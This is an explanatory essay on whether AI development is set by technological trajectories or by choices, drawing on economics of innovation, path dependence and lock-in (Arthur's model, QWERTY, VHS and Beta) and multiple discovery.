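# Does AI follow a technological trajectory, or do individual choices set its course?

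## What is a technological trajectory, and what does it leave to choice?

A technological trajectory is the line of improvement that engineers follow when many of them work on the same class of problems in the same general way. Economists developed the idea in the late 1970s and early 1980s to explain why competing firms, with no common plan, often improved technologies such as aircraft and computer chips in much the same direction for decades. Some people hold that artificial intelligence (AI) will reach much the same place whoever builds it, while others hold that particular researchers, companies and governments set its course and could still change it. Both positions depend on how technology develops in general, and most of the literature on that question is about ships, steel and semiconductors.

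The idea of a technological trajectory is much older than the term. Bernard de Mandeville, writing in the early eighteenth century, admired the first-rate warship as a glorious machine but credited it to time and the experience of many generations of similar natural ability, rather than to genius. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009), a survey of the field, opens with this passage. In Dosi and Nelson's reading, Mandeville granted that the shipwrights had skill and purpose, but rejected the idea that a few exceptional minds or a rational plan accounted for the design. Each generation worked somewhat short-sightedly, and later builders learned from the mistakes of earlier ones.

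Economists in this tradition call their approach evolutionary. Dosi and Nelson (1993), in *Evolutionary Theories in Economics*, define an evolutionary explanation as one that accounts for what a thing is by how it got there. It needs a source of random variation and a mechanism that systematically selects among the variants. Building a house fits the definition if the builder starts from a tentative plan, with some features in it by chance, and revises it during construction, but not if the builder follows a finished blueprint. A design's survival in such a process is weak evidence of merit, because it shows only that the design beat the rivals it happened to face under the conditions at the time. It doesn't show whether everyone would have been better off with some other design.

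### Natural trajectories and paradigms

Nelson and Winter (1977), in *In search of useful theory of innovation*, used the phrase "natural trajectory" for a direction of advance that recurs across many industries. The main example is mechanisation. In many countries, and largely regardless of whether labour was cheap or expensive, engineers replaced human and animal effort with machines, and more recently human cognition and control with information processing. Writing with Dosi, Nelson later conceded that nothing about the trajectory is, strictly speaking, natural.

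Nelson and Winter argued in their 1982 book that such lines persist partly because today's research yields both a better product and the starting point for tomorrow's research. Pavitt (2002), in *Knowledge about knowledge since Nelson & Winter*, considers this emphasis on the cumulative character of useful knowledge a major step forward. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people acquire it by practice and cannot fully write it down. A firm therefore has to build on what it already knows and cannot switch to any technology it likes just by buying blueprints.

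The Italian economist Giovanni Dosi asked where a technology's direction comes from. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi (1982) borrowed the word "paradigm" from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who had used it for the shared assumptions within which scientists in a mature field work. A technological paradigm is a shared way of solving a class of technical problems. The semiconductor and the internal combustion engine are both examples.

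According to Dosi and Nelson, a paradigm contains a body of practice, the equipment it requires, and usually a notion of what the finished artefact should look like. It also contains a body of understanding, part of it private to firms and much of it common to the profession, which includes an imperfect account of why the current practice works. Engineers also take from the paradigm a picture of what users want and a standard for judging results.

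Researchers' and engineers' training, tools and accepted measures of progress steer them toward certain problems. Chip engineers look for ways to make circuits smaller, for machines that can write such small circuits, and for better logic to put on them. Drug researchers look for molecules that fit a receptor and act on a disease. The same influences also exclude some solutions, mostly without anyone forbidding them. Engineers have no training or tools for the excluded approaches, and the clumsy first versions look bad by the accepted measures.

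A paradigm can constrain how people search for a product more than it constrains the product itself. Chemists who search in similar ways may find drugs for the same illness that have quite different molecular structures, whereas a 1937 Volkswagen Beetle and a 2000 Ferrari share a basic design. So two laboratories working within one paradigm won't necessarily make similar products.

### The trade-offs that define a trajectory

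Engineers can rarely improve one quality of a machine without giving up some of another. Dosi's trajectory is the path along which they improve these trade-offs. For aircraft, the relevant quantities are engine power, take-off weight, cruising speed, wing load and range. Researchers who plotted them over time found that civilian and military aircraft followed separate paths, each with steady improvement that was roughly linear on a logarithmic scale. In microelectronics, the quantities are circuit density, computing speed and cost per bit, and the improvement has been exponential.

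Dosi and Nelson argue that such order arises because only some combinations of inputs work, and engineers know how to make only some of those work. A mixture of 90% eggs and 10% flour, for example, makes an omelette and never a cake, whatever flour costs. Standard economic reasoning gives no reason to expect this order. If technology were perfectly malleable, designs would vary to suit differences in buyers' tastes and in countries' wages and material prices, and would vary more over time.

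Dosi and Nelson report that analysts have generally found trajectories when they plotted an artefact's main features over time, but admit that production processes have been studied far less than products. The evidence has two other limits. The plots follow technologies that lasted long enough to have a history, and they measure the qualities that engineers working in the paradigm were trying to improve. Such a plot would look orderly even if the choice of paradigm had been an accident. The plots are therefore good evidence that development keeps a direction once it has one, but provide little evidence of how it got that direction.

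Many trajectories also take the form of a learning curve, in which cost falls as production accumulates:

p = αX^β

Here p is the cost of a unit, X is the total number of units made, and α and β are constants that differ between technologies, with β negative when costs fall. If β were −0.32, each doubling of total output would cut the unit cost by about 20%, because 2 to the power −0.32 is roughly 0.80. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two to three years, describes change over time rather than with total output. The two forms are consistent if total output grows exponentially, so that X = X₀e^(gt), where g is its growth rate and t is time. Substituting this into the cost equation gives p = αX₀^β·e^(βgt), so cost falls exponentially over time.

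In a steadily growing industry, the same data fit both descriptions, but the two have very different implications for anyone who wants to slow or redirect a technology. If experience in production drives the improvement, a society can stop the trajectory by stopping production, whereas improvement that comes from a general advance of knowledge elsewhere will continue anyway. The Swedish steel mill at Horndal (economists write of the "Horndahl effect") raised its productivity by about 2% a year with unchanged equipment, which suggests that practice alone can improve productivity considerably. But the case does not settle which explanation is right, because experience and time increased together there too.

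A trajectory also leaves more open than one would expect from the smooth curves. Producers keep exploring different trade-offs within it, and the market sorts their products slowly and imperfectly. Engineers can extrapolate the curve to get a useful picture of where the technology is heading, but they can't reliably estimate what the next step will cost, when it will come or which firm will profit. Dosi and Nelson point to systematic errors in forecasts of all three.

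### Against demand-pull and technology-push

Dosi objected to two older accounts of invention. In demand-pull theories, buyers' needs lead to inventions, and prices signal those needs. He argued that this reduces innovation to a mere reaction, as if firms picked what they needed from a black box of ready-made possibilities. In the extreme form of technology-push theories, causes run only from science to technology to the economy. This leaves out how economic conditions evidently influence which possibilities people pursue.

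Swiss firms have long been strong in marine engines and pharmaceuticals. Pavitt explains this by what the firms already knew. They had mastered machinery and synthetic dyes for the textile trade, and they carried that knowledge into related fields. National demand is a weaker explanation, because Switzerland has neither a large navy nor an unusual demand for medicines.

Dosi's answer is that the role of economic forces changes from stage to stage. While several candidate paradigms are competing, markets and institutions help to decide which one gets money, promotion and a foothold. Once a paradigm is established, changes in relative prices still influence the direction of work, but only within the paradigm's boundaries. Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini (2002), in *Technology and the Economy*, therefore expect the same regularities to appear under different market conditions and to break mainly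 when the underlying knowledge changes radically. They offer this as a first rough approximation. They treat two questions as matters of degree: how far money can shape a technology, and whether there are hard natural limits to what social bargaining can obtain from it.

Dosi claimed only modest predictive power for his theory. The STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a short summary of his 1982 paper, notes that he could not show that economic and institutional forces have a predetermined outcome, and so offered no mathematical model to predict or engineer a particular paradigm. He also acknowledged that the analogy between science and technology might be loose. Pavitt does not fault such theories for not making predictions, since Darwin's theory has the same limitation. But this limitation means that nobody can cite Dosi as proof that a given technology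 was inevitable.

### How a new paradigm displaces an old one

Before the transistor, electronic equipment ran on thermionic valves, glass tubes that control a current in a vacuum. Engineers worked on heat loss, vacuum quality, size and reliability. With solid-state components, heat loss mattered relatively less and miniaturisation became far more important. The new paradigm changed what counted as progress, so past improvements in valves were no guide to how solid-state components would develop.

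Dosi and Nelson call an advance "radical" only if it belongs to a change of paradigm. They call any advance along an existing trajectory "normal", however large or fast it is. Rapid progress by itself therefore doesn't show that a field has changed direction.

Learning is local and cumulative, because engineers search near the techniques they already use and past experience feeds later success. Dosi and colleagues note that this is called the "Matthew effect", after the Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. It puts a new technology at a disadvantage, since its mature rival has decades of improvement behind it. One way to overcome this is to start in a niche market. Pavitt cites Frank Geels's work on the steamship, in which a transition involves a period of variety and experiment, then use in niche markets, then a wider rearrangement of designs, infrastructure and beliefs.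 Pavitt adds that when established firms fail during such transitions, it is now more often because they did not adapt their organisation than because they could not master the new technology.

### Path dependence and inevitability

Writers on technology often blur path dependence, increasing returns and lock-in. Path dependence means that what happens depends on the order of earlier events, so a different early history could have led to a different outcome. A common cause is increasing returns, where each adoption or investment makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter. The result may be lock-in, where leaving the established technology costs more than any single user or firm will pay. Economists have modelled how a small early accident can permanently decide which technology prevails under increasing returns.

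Convergence is the claim that different people, starting from different points, arrive at similar technologies. The usual evidence for it is multiple discovery, in which two or more people or groups independently make the same discovery or invention. Technological determinism is a broader family of views which hold that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Determinists normally expect convergence, but someone can believe in convergence without being a determinist, because similar human needs, rather than technology's own logic, might lead different societies to the same inventions.

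When people call a technology inevitable, they usually mean convergence, which is nearly the opposite of path dependence. The table shows what to expect under each view if history ran again from some early date, with different people and different accidents. It also includes a third view, free steering, in which people can direct technology more or less as they wish at any stage.

| View | What a rerun of history would produce | Effect of an early choice | Effect of a late choice |
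|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Much the same technologies, perhaps at other dates | Washes out | Washes out |
| Path dependence | Possibly a quite different technology, just as firmly established | Large, and lasting | Small, unless someone bears the cost of leaving |
| Free steering | Whatever people in that history wanted and worked for | Real, but later people can reverse it | Real, and about as large as an early one |

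Convergence and path dependence are easy to confuse because they look the same from inside a mature industry. An engineer may find that every promising project lies along the existing trajectory and that investors will fund nothing else. This strong constraint may come from nature, in which case it would have arisen in any other history too, or from earlier decisions that could have gone differently. The engineer's experience cannot separate these explanations. Doing so requires looking at the early period, when alternatives were still viable, or at people who worked on the same problem without knowing of each other.

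Dosi's theory describes what happens once a paradigm is in place, and includes the claim that economic and institutional forces help select it. This leaves open whether a trajectory is a case of convergence, where one candidate was so much better that any society would have settled on it, or of path dependence, where several would have worked and one won because of timing or a well-placed customer. The smooth curve that follows could look the same in both cases.

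Whether technologies converge also depends largely on how alike two of them must be to count as "much the same". Convergence is easy to believe for a category as broad as "machines that fly", but much harder to believe for a particular wing or engine. Someone who believes in convergence and someone who believes in path dependence may no longer disagree once they settle on a level of detail.

A technology's course can depend on people's choices without anyone controlling it. Under path dependence, an early choice can have enormous effects that the people making it may not foresee. The uncertainty that Dosi and Nelson describe is greatest when a paradigm is young and there is no trajectory yet to extrapolate. By the time anyone can see which decision mattered, it has become harder to undo.

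### What a choice could change, and whose choice it is

Whether a technology could have developed differently is more than one question. A choice might change whether the technology arrives at all, when it arrives, the order in which it and other technologies appear, or the form it takes. Order includes, for instance, whether a defence is ready before the weapon it protects against. Form means the design that becomes standard and the purposes it serves. Steering means deliberately changing the timing, order or form. Restraint means choosing not to develop or deploy a technology that is available or could be developed.

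The answers can differ within a single case. Someone who believes in convergence has to doubt that choices affect whether a technology arrives, and mostly has to doubt that they affect its form, but can still believe that they have large effects on timing. If an inventor finds something ten years before the next person would have, the inventor's counterfactual impact (the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise) is those ten years and everything that followed from having them. That may matter a great deal to the people who lived through them, even if the technology ends up identical.

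The room for choice also depends on who is choosing, and the evolutionary tradition leaves a single person rather little. Mandeville's shipwrights were interchangeable, and Pavitt remarks that new products do not come simply from one person's flash of genius, since they also need knowledge accumulated across many fields. This is evidence against the lone inventor as a full explanation of new products. It is weaker evidence against the influence of someone who chooses between two immature approaches, because the accumulated knowledge may support either.

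A firm has more resources than an individual, and firms in the same industry differ persistently in what they know how to do and how well they do it. But most of their freedom is in choosing among the trade-offs along a trajectory. A firm that leaves the trajectory gives up the advantages it has accumulated, while its competitors keep theirs.

States can fund work that no market would support, and they can buy technology to meet their own needs. The separate military line in aircraft shows that different requirements can sustain a different trajectory within the same field of engineering. But controlling a project doesn't let a state decide what will work. The *Vasa*, a seventeenth-century Swedish warship, sank almost at once because, according to Dosi and Nelson, the king had intervened in the design and upset the technical balance between its parts.

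Finally, some outcomes can be changed only if everyone, or at least everyone able to build the technology, acts together. One firm or country that holds back may delay a technology or alter its form, but the technology will still arrive if others carry on. Whether they carry on depends largely on what they would lose by stopping. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has argued that economic and military competition can push whole societies towards technologies that few of their members would have chosen.

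## How can an early accident lock in a technology?

Even when people are not competing with one another, they can end up with a technology that few of them would have chosen. This can happen whenever each newcomer gains by doing what earlier users did. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gave the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers don't mind which side of the road they use. Some keep left and some keep right, until by chance one side gets far enough ahead that everyone else has good reason to join it. A dog running into the road on the first day could decide the outcome. Nobody could predict the winning side from the drivers' preferences, and it would be wrong to conclude later that it won because it was better.

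W. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford, modeled this process for technologies. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he concluded that random events can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily the best one. No one could have predicted from supply and demand which technology it would be, and ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily dislodge it.

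### Two kinds of adopter

In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete one. People choose between them one person at a time, each when their old equipment wears out, and keep whatever they choose. Half of the people, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. The two types arrive in random order, and each person takes the technology with the higher payoff for them at that moment.

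| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology. The a and b terms are what a person would get from A and B if nobody had adopted them before, so a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S. r and s are what the two types gain from each earlier adoption. One source of these gains is experience, as when supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once they had spent time in the air.

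An S-type gives up B for A when

a_S + s·n_A > b_S + s·n_B

which rearranges to

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

S-types therefore choose A once its lead exceeds their taste gap divided by their gain per earlier adopter. R-types already prefer A, so from then on every new adopter chooses A and its lead keeps growing. Likewise, once n_B − n_A exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r, every new adopter chooses B.

Suppose both types have a taste gap of 2 and gain 0.1 from each earlier adopter. A lead of 20 adopters then gives an extra benefit of 20 × 0.1 = 2, which leaves people who prefer the trailing technology indifferent. If they follow their own taste when indifferent, lock-in comes at a lead of 21.

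Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, like the toss of a coin. Let T(d) be the average number of adoptions still to come before lock-in when A leads by d. One adoption happens, and the lead becomes either d + 1 or d − 1, so

T(d) = 1 + ½T(d + 1) + ½T(d − 1), with T(21) = T(−21) = 0

The solution is T(d) = 21² − d². When neither technology starts ahead, lock-in takes 441 adoptions on average, but half of all runs lock in within about 330 and roughly 8% take more than a thousand. A's chance of winning is (d + 21)/42, which is 50% at the start and about 74% once A happens to be ten ahead.

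The lock-in also becomes harder to reverse as more people adopt A. When A first locks in, an S-type is better off with A by only 21 × 0.1 − 2 = 0.1, so a slightly larger subsidy to B would lead S-types to choose B again, and either technology could still win. A hundred adoptions later, the subsidy would have to exceed 10.1.

Early accidents are most likely to decide the outcome when tastes are evenly split. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical note that analyses the model as a random walk, includes a formula for cases where the split is uneven. If 51% of people preferred A in the example above, A would win about 70% of the time, and if 55% did, it would win more than 98% of the time. These odds depend on the strength of the increasing returns. If each earlier adoption were worth 1 instead of 0.1, a technology would lock in once it led by three adoptions,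 and one with 55% support would win only about 65% of the time. Stronger increasing returns make accidents matter more because a technology can lock in before enough people have chosen for the majority's preference to show.

### When accidents wash out

Under constant returns, r and s are zero, so R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B. The lead still changes at random, but its typical size grows only with about the square root of the number of adoptions. After 10,000 adoptions the lead is typically around 100, so one technology has about 50.5% of the market and the other has 49.5%.

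Diminishing returns pull the shares together more strongly. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as it spreads because good dam sites become scarce. If each earlier adoption lowered the next adopter's payoff by 0.1 instead of raising it by 0.1, then once a technology led by more than 20 adoptions, even people who naturally prefer it would choose its rival, and its lead would shrink. In both cases, the order in which people arrive doesn't affect the eventual shares.

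Increasing returns do not always produce a single winner. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if users run out of things to learn and the benefits level off. Technologies can also coexist if users' needs remain different. For example, two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted until the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle a wider range of cotton.

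The model also does not show that the worse technology tends to win. Neither technology in the worked example is worse, and half of the people get the one they like whichever wins, so the accident has a large and permanent effect but does no harm overall. Harm requires something else, such as technologies that improve at different rates. Arthur's 1989 article gives an example in which everyone has the same tastes. The first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster and would be better once more than thirty people had adopted it. The first person takes A, which makes A still more attractive to the second, and nobody ever adopts B. This outcome is poor, but it is not accidental, since any order of arrival would have produced it.

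### The Pólya urn

Economists often explain path dependence with the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour, then repeats this indefinitely. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. After a hundred draws the urn holds 102 balls, so one more makes almost no difference. The share of red therefore settles at some value between 0 and 1, which the first few draws largely determine.

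This basic urn does not produce a monopoly, because the chance of drawing red rises only in proportion to its share. In versions where the chance rises faster than the share, one colour takes over completely. Arthur and the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski proved general results about such urns. David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) used their results to explain why almost every keyboard in the English-speaking world has the same layout.

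### The QWERTY keyboard

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, began his account with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer and, by David's count, the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. In the machine that Sholes and his partners built in 1867, the typebars struck the paper from underneath, where the typist couldn't see them. When two bars jammed, the machine kept printing the same letter until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce these jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics made the last changes, which included moving R into the top row so that a salesman could quickly type TYPE WRITER from that row alone.

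QWERTY's position was weak for years. There were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rivals had designs that avoided the jamming problem, and some had a more sensible keyboard, with a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving rapidly towards QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

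David's explanation begins with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which people first developed on Remington's keyboard. He identified three conditions that turned this small lead into lock-in:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A machine was useful only to an employer who could find typists trained on its layout. Deep learning and graphics chips are a later example of two things that developed to suit each other.
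- **Economies of scale.** Each QWERTY machine that a firm bought made QWERTY training more valuable, and each newly trained typist made the machines more valuable.
- **Quasi-irreversible investment.** Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, whereas manufacturers could change theirs cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. Learners also wanted the layout they thought would become standard, which probably added to the effect.

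David then claimed that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". In the 1930s August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a layout that he said was faster and less tiring. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of their return to full-time work. If so, millions of people were using an inferior keyboard that they could profitably have replaced.

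### The attack on the keyboard story

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reported virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. They retold their findings for a general audience in *Typing Errors*, published in Reason in 1996. They had searched several major libraries for the Navy study before finding a copy at an organisation called Dvorak International.

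The Navy's study of the Dvorak keyboard was poor. It retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. A comparison group of 18 typists, given further training on QWERTY, improved by only 28% from 29 words a minute. But nobody recorded how the experimenters had chosen the comparison group or whether its members were similar in ability. The experimenters also scored the groups differently, comparing the first and last tests for the Dvorak typists but the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY typists. Because people improve during training, averaging raises the starting score and lowers the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. According to Earle Strong, a professor who later ran his own test,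 Dvorak, who owned the patent, had conducted the Navy experiment himself.

Strong did his test in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak, and they needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speeds. He then trained them further alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Two smaller studies in the 1970s found that after about 100 hours on Dvorak, typists were roughly as fast as they had been before. Comparisons based on hand and finger movements put the difference between the layouts at a few percentage points.

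Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the popular account that QWERTY won its reputation at an 1888 contest in Cincinnati, where the world's only touch typist happened to use a Remington. Newspapers of the time reported many such contests. Within months, two men demonstrated the rival Caligraph, one typing 142 words a minute for five minutes and the other typing 129 words a minute blindfolded. Firms were then buying their first typewriters and typists were learning from scratch, so a clearly better layout had a real chance.

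This evidence refutes the ten-day claim, but it is less damaging to David's account of how QWERTY won. Strong tested whether people who already knew QWERTY should switch, and a theory of lock-in predicts that they should not. A better test of the original choice would compare beginners of equal ability learning each layout. Dvorak attempted this, but he compared pupils of different ages in different schools. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that few people switched after computers made it nearly free to change a keyboard's layout. But retraining still costs as much as before, and David said this was the cost that mattered.

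The evidence from finger movements is harder for David to answer, since it does not depend on what typists already know. If Dvorak's layout is only a few per cent better, QWERTY's success has done very little harm, however it came about. In *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), Neil Kay later defended the historical half of David's argument. He used probability calculations and simple electronic searches to check several supposed myths about QWERTY's origins, and found strong support for the view that its development was path dependent and owed much to particular historical circumstances. The keyboard may therefore be a good example of a lasting accident, though not of one that did much harm.

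### Three degrees of path dependence

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis extended their criticism to the theory itself. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* argued that economists were using "path dependence" for three different claims, and that evidence for the weaker claims was making the strongest one look plausible. They illustrated the differences with two home video formats of the late 1970s, Sony's Beta and the eventual winner, VHS.

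| Degree | What someone claims | What it would mean for VHS and Beta |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice had lasting effects, and the result is as good as any alternative | The formats were equally good, and chance picked VHS |
| Second | The choice turned out badly, but nobody could have known at the time | Beta later proved better, in ways that early buyers could not foresee |
| Third | A better and feasible alternative was known, or could have been, and people still did not take it | Most buyers preferred Beta, but each was unaware that the others did too |

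Only the third-degree claim implies an avoidable error. First-degree outcomes do no harm. Second-degree outcomes are regrettable, but people made the best decision they could with the information they had. Liebowitz and Margolis also count the cost of switching, so by their standard, keeping a format is not an error if moving everyone to a better one would cost more than the benefit.

They expected third-degree cases to be rare, because someone who knows of a better path can make money by getting others to take it. Suppose that businesses benefit from being near one another, and that site A is better for the first few arrivals but site B would eventually be better. A landowner at B can offer the early firms cheap leases and recover the cost from higher rents later. The owner of a patented technology can do much the same with low introductory prices. Arthur's model rules out such tactics because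 nobody in it owns the technologies or can manipulate their prices.

The history of home video fits their argument well. Sony introduced Betamax in 1975 with tapes that lasted one hour. VHS had a larger cassette, which allowed a longer recording at any given tape speed. When RCA launched a VHS machine in the United States in 1977, it advertised four hours of recording for $1,000. Zenith cut the price of its Beta machine to $996, but VHS was outselling Beta within months, and by mid-1979 the ratio was more than two to one. By 1984 Sony was the only manufacturer that had not adopted VHS. Expert reviewers found no consistent difference in picture quality. Beta had the early lead and lost it because buyers wanted longer recordings. Arthur had described the two formats as starting at about the same time, with luck and corporate manoeuvring giving one an advantage over the other.

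Ownership is a less convincing remedy for other technologies. If anyone may use a method, no owner can recover the cost of subsidising its first users. Where there is an owner, they may lack the money or fail to persuade investors that the early losses will pay off. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and it still didn't replace QWERTY, which suggests either that it was not much better or that ownership isn't always enough.

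Liebowitz and Margolis use their classification to ask whether markets make mistakes that someone could correct. For convergence, the question is whether a technology could have developed differently, and that requires only first-degree path dependence, which they consider commonplace. If two designs were equally good and one won by chance, the other could have won instead, even though no economist would call the result a failure.

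The second-degree cases are probably the most important for new technologies and the hardest to establish. In Arthur's example, steam and petrol cars competed in the 1890s, and petrol took a decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol, and mass production extended the lead. Arthur cited a 1970 NASA study which concluded that engineers could design a steam system that weighed about the same as a conventional one and had no higher fuel costs.

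Liebowitz and Margolis objected to arguments of this kind, using the electric car as their example. Electric cars might have been better by the 1990s if manufacturers had spent the century improving batteries, but nobody can know what that research would have found, so in their view the claim can be neither proved nor refuted. They are right that we can't settle it from one history. That makes the claim uncertain rather than false, and it is just as uncertain that petrol would have won in every history.

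### Running history more than once

Researchers can repeat the early period in laboratory markets. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran such markets to see whether people would stay with an inferior product over time. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts that they found no case of this, and concluded in 2009 that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace". This is evidence against third-degree lock-in where people can recognise the better product, but it is weaker for technologies such as steam cars, whose eventual quality nobody knows until someone has developed them.

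The closest thing to a large-scale rerun of history is an experiment with pop songs. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 participants to an online music market, where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. One group saw no information about other people's choices, and the researchers used this group's downloads as a measure of each song's quality. They assigned everyone else at random to one of eight "worlds", where people could see how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so differences between the results could come only from chance and from how people responded to each other's choices.

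The worlds produced different hits. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. When people could see earlier downloads, popular songs also became more popular and unpopular songs less popular. The researchers ran one version of the experiment with the songs in a grid and another with the songs in a single list ranked by downloads, which made popularity much more prominent. With this stronger social influence, success became more unequal and less predictable.

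Quality still limited how well or badly a song could do. Salganik and colleagues found that songs of the highest quality seldom flopped and those of the lowest seldom became hits, while the songs in between could end up almost anywhere. Knowing a song's quality would therefore have helped rule out the extreme outcomes, but not predict how most songs ranked.

A second experiment, with 12,207 participants, tested whether false information about popularity could have a lasting effect. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, let a music market develop and then showed new participants an inverted ranking, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs gradually recovered their popularity.

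These experiments show directly that identical starting conditions can lead to different and lasting results, which no study of a single technology can do. Accidents might matter even more for technologies than for songs. A typist or a factory has to commit to one system and spend time or money to switch, whereas a listener can download several songs and loses nothing by ignoring the popular ones. Technologies can also improve as more people use them, while songs do not improve with more downloads. On the other hand, accidents might matter less for technologies because nobody in the music market had money at stake or could profit by promoting a neglected song, and because tastes in music vary more than opinions about whether an engine works.

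The music results suggest that accidents will seldom make the worst technology dominant when technologies differ greatly in quality and people can see the difference early. Arthur's model leads to the same conclusion when the gains from earlier adoption build up slowly and a clear majority prefers one technology. But the music researchers could measure a song's quality separately, by asking people who had not seen anyone else's choices. A young technology has no equivalent measure, because its quality depends partly on how much work people have already put into it. A steam car that looked far worse than a petrol car in 1910 might have been a worse idea, or it might have had ten fewer years of engineering.

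## Would the same inventions come whoever made them?

The history of a single technology can show how many people were close to the invention that succeeded, though not how well a rejected alternative would have done. If several people reached the invention independently, the early death of any one of them would probably have made little difference. Such cases are common. Four observers, including Galileo, independently discovered sunspots in 1611. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at the theory of natural selection, and Darwin published his version only after learning of Wallace's.

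In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. *Convergence*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's book *What Technology Wants*, describes how they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for them. They found five men with claims to be the sole inventor of the steamboat, and at least six who had independently applied electricity to the railway. They asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

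The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave this idea its best-known form. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem, because of either a social need or developments within the science. He also held that multiple discoveries are the normal case and that single discoveries need special explanation. Many discoveries appear single only because other researchers stopped working on the problem when they heard of the discovery. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard, for example, described dropping a set of questions after seeing others pursue the same line of work.

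Surveys give this some support. Kelly cites one from 1974 in which 62% of 1,718 American scientists said that someone else had anticipated their work at least once. Among 203 British high-energy physicists, the figure was 64%. The scientists were giving their own impressions of whole careers, so the surveys don't show what share of discoveries were made more than once. A study of patent disputes found that in 70% of cases both sides could prove they had a working model within a year of each other. But people who dispute priority have usually invented similar things at similar times, and the study doesn't cover inventions that nobody else claimed.

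Kelly offers three kinds of evidence for inevitability, and the first is multiple discovery. The second is that technologies appeared in a similar order on continents that had little contact. The third and weakest is that modern sequences of improvement, such as Moore's law, are hard to stop or divert, which lock-in would also explain.

### How many multiples chance would produce

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples. Some apples attract several hands and others attract none. When many people search independently and each has only a small chance of making any particular discovery, the number of finders follows a Poisson distribution:

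P(k) = μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!

Here P(k) is the probability that exactly k people make a given discovery, and μ is the average number of finders per possible discovery. With μ = 1, the chance that nobody makes it is e^(−1), or about 36.8%. The chance of exactly one finder is the same, which leaves about 26.4% for two or more. People therefore make about 63.2% of the possible discoveries, and 26.4/63.2, or about 42%, of those are multiples.

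| Average number of finders | Possible discoveries that nobody makes | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 97% |

There can therefore be many multiples even if people miss more than a third of what they could have found. For 99% of possible discoveries to be made, the average would have to be about 4.6, and roughly 95% of actual discoveries would then be multiples.

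The psychologist Dean Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others and found that the proportions of twofold, threefold and larger multiples fitted a Poisson curve. Kelly takes this as a sign that inventors are largely interchangeable. He may well be right, but a discovery can still be missed even if any inventor could have made it. In Price's orchard, any picker could have taken any apple, yet 37% of the apples were left on the tree.

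However, the model covers only one period, and a missed discovery can be made later. If each possible discovery gets an average of one new finder per decade, 37% remain unmade after the first decade, 14% after the second and 5% after the third. As long as people keep looking, chance has less and less effect on whether a discovery is made, though it still has a large effect on when.

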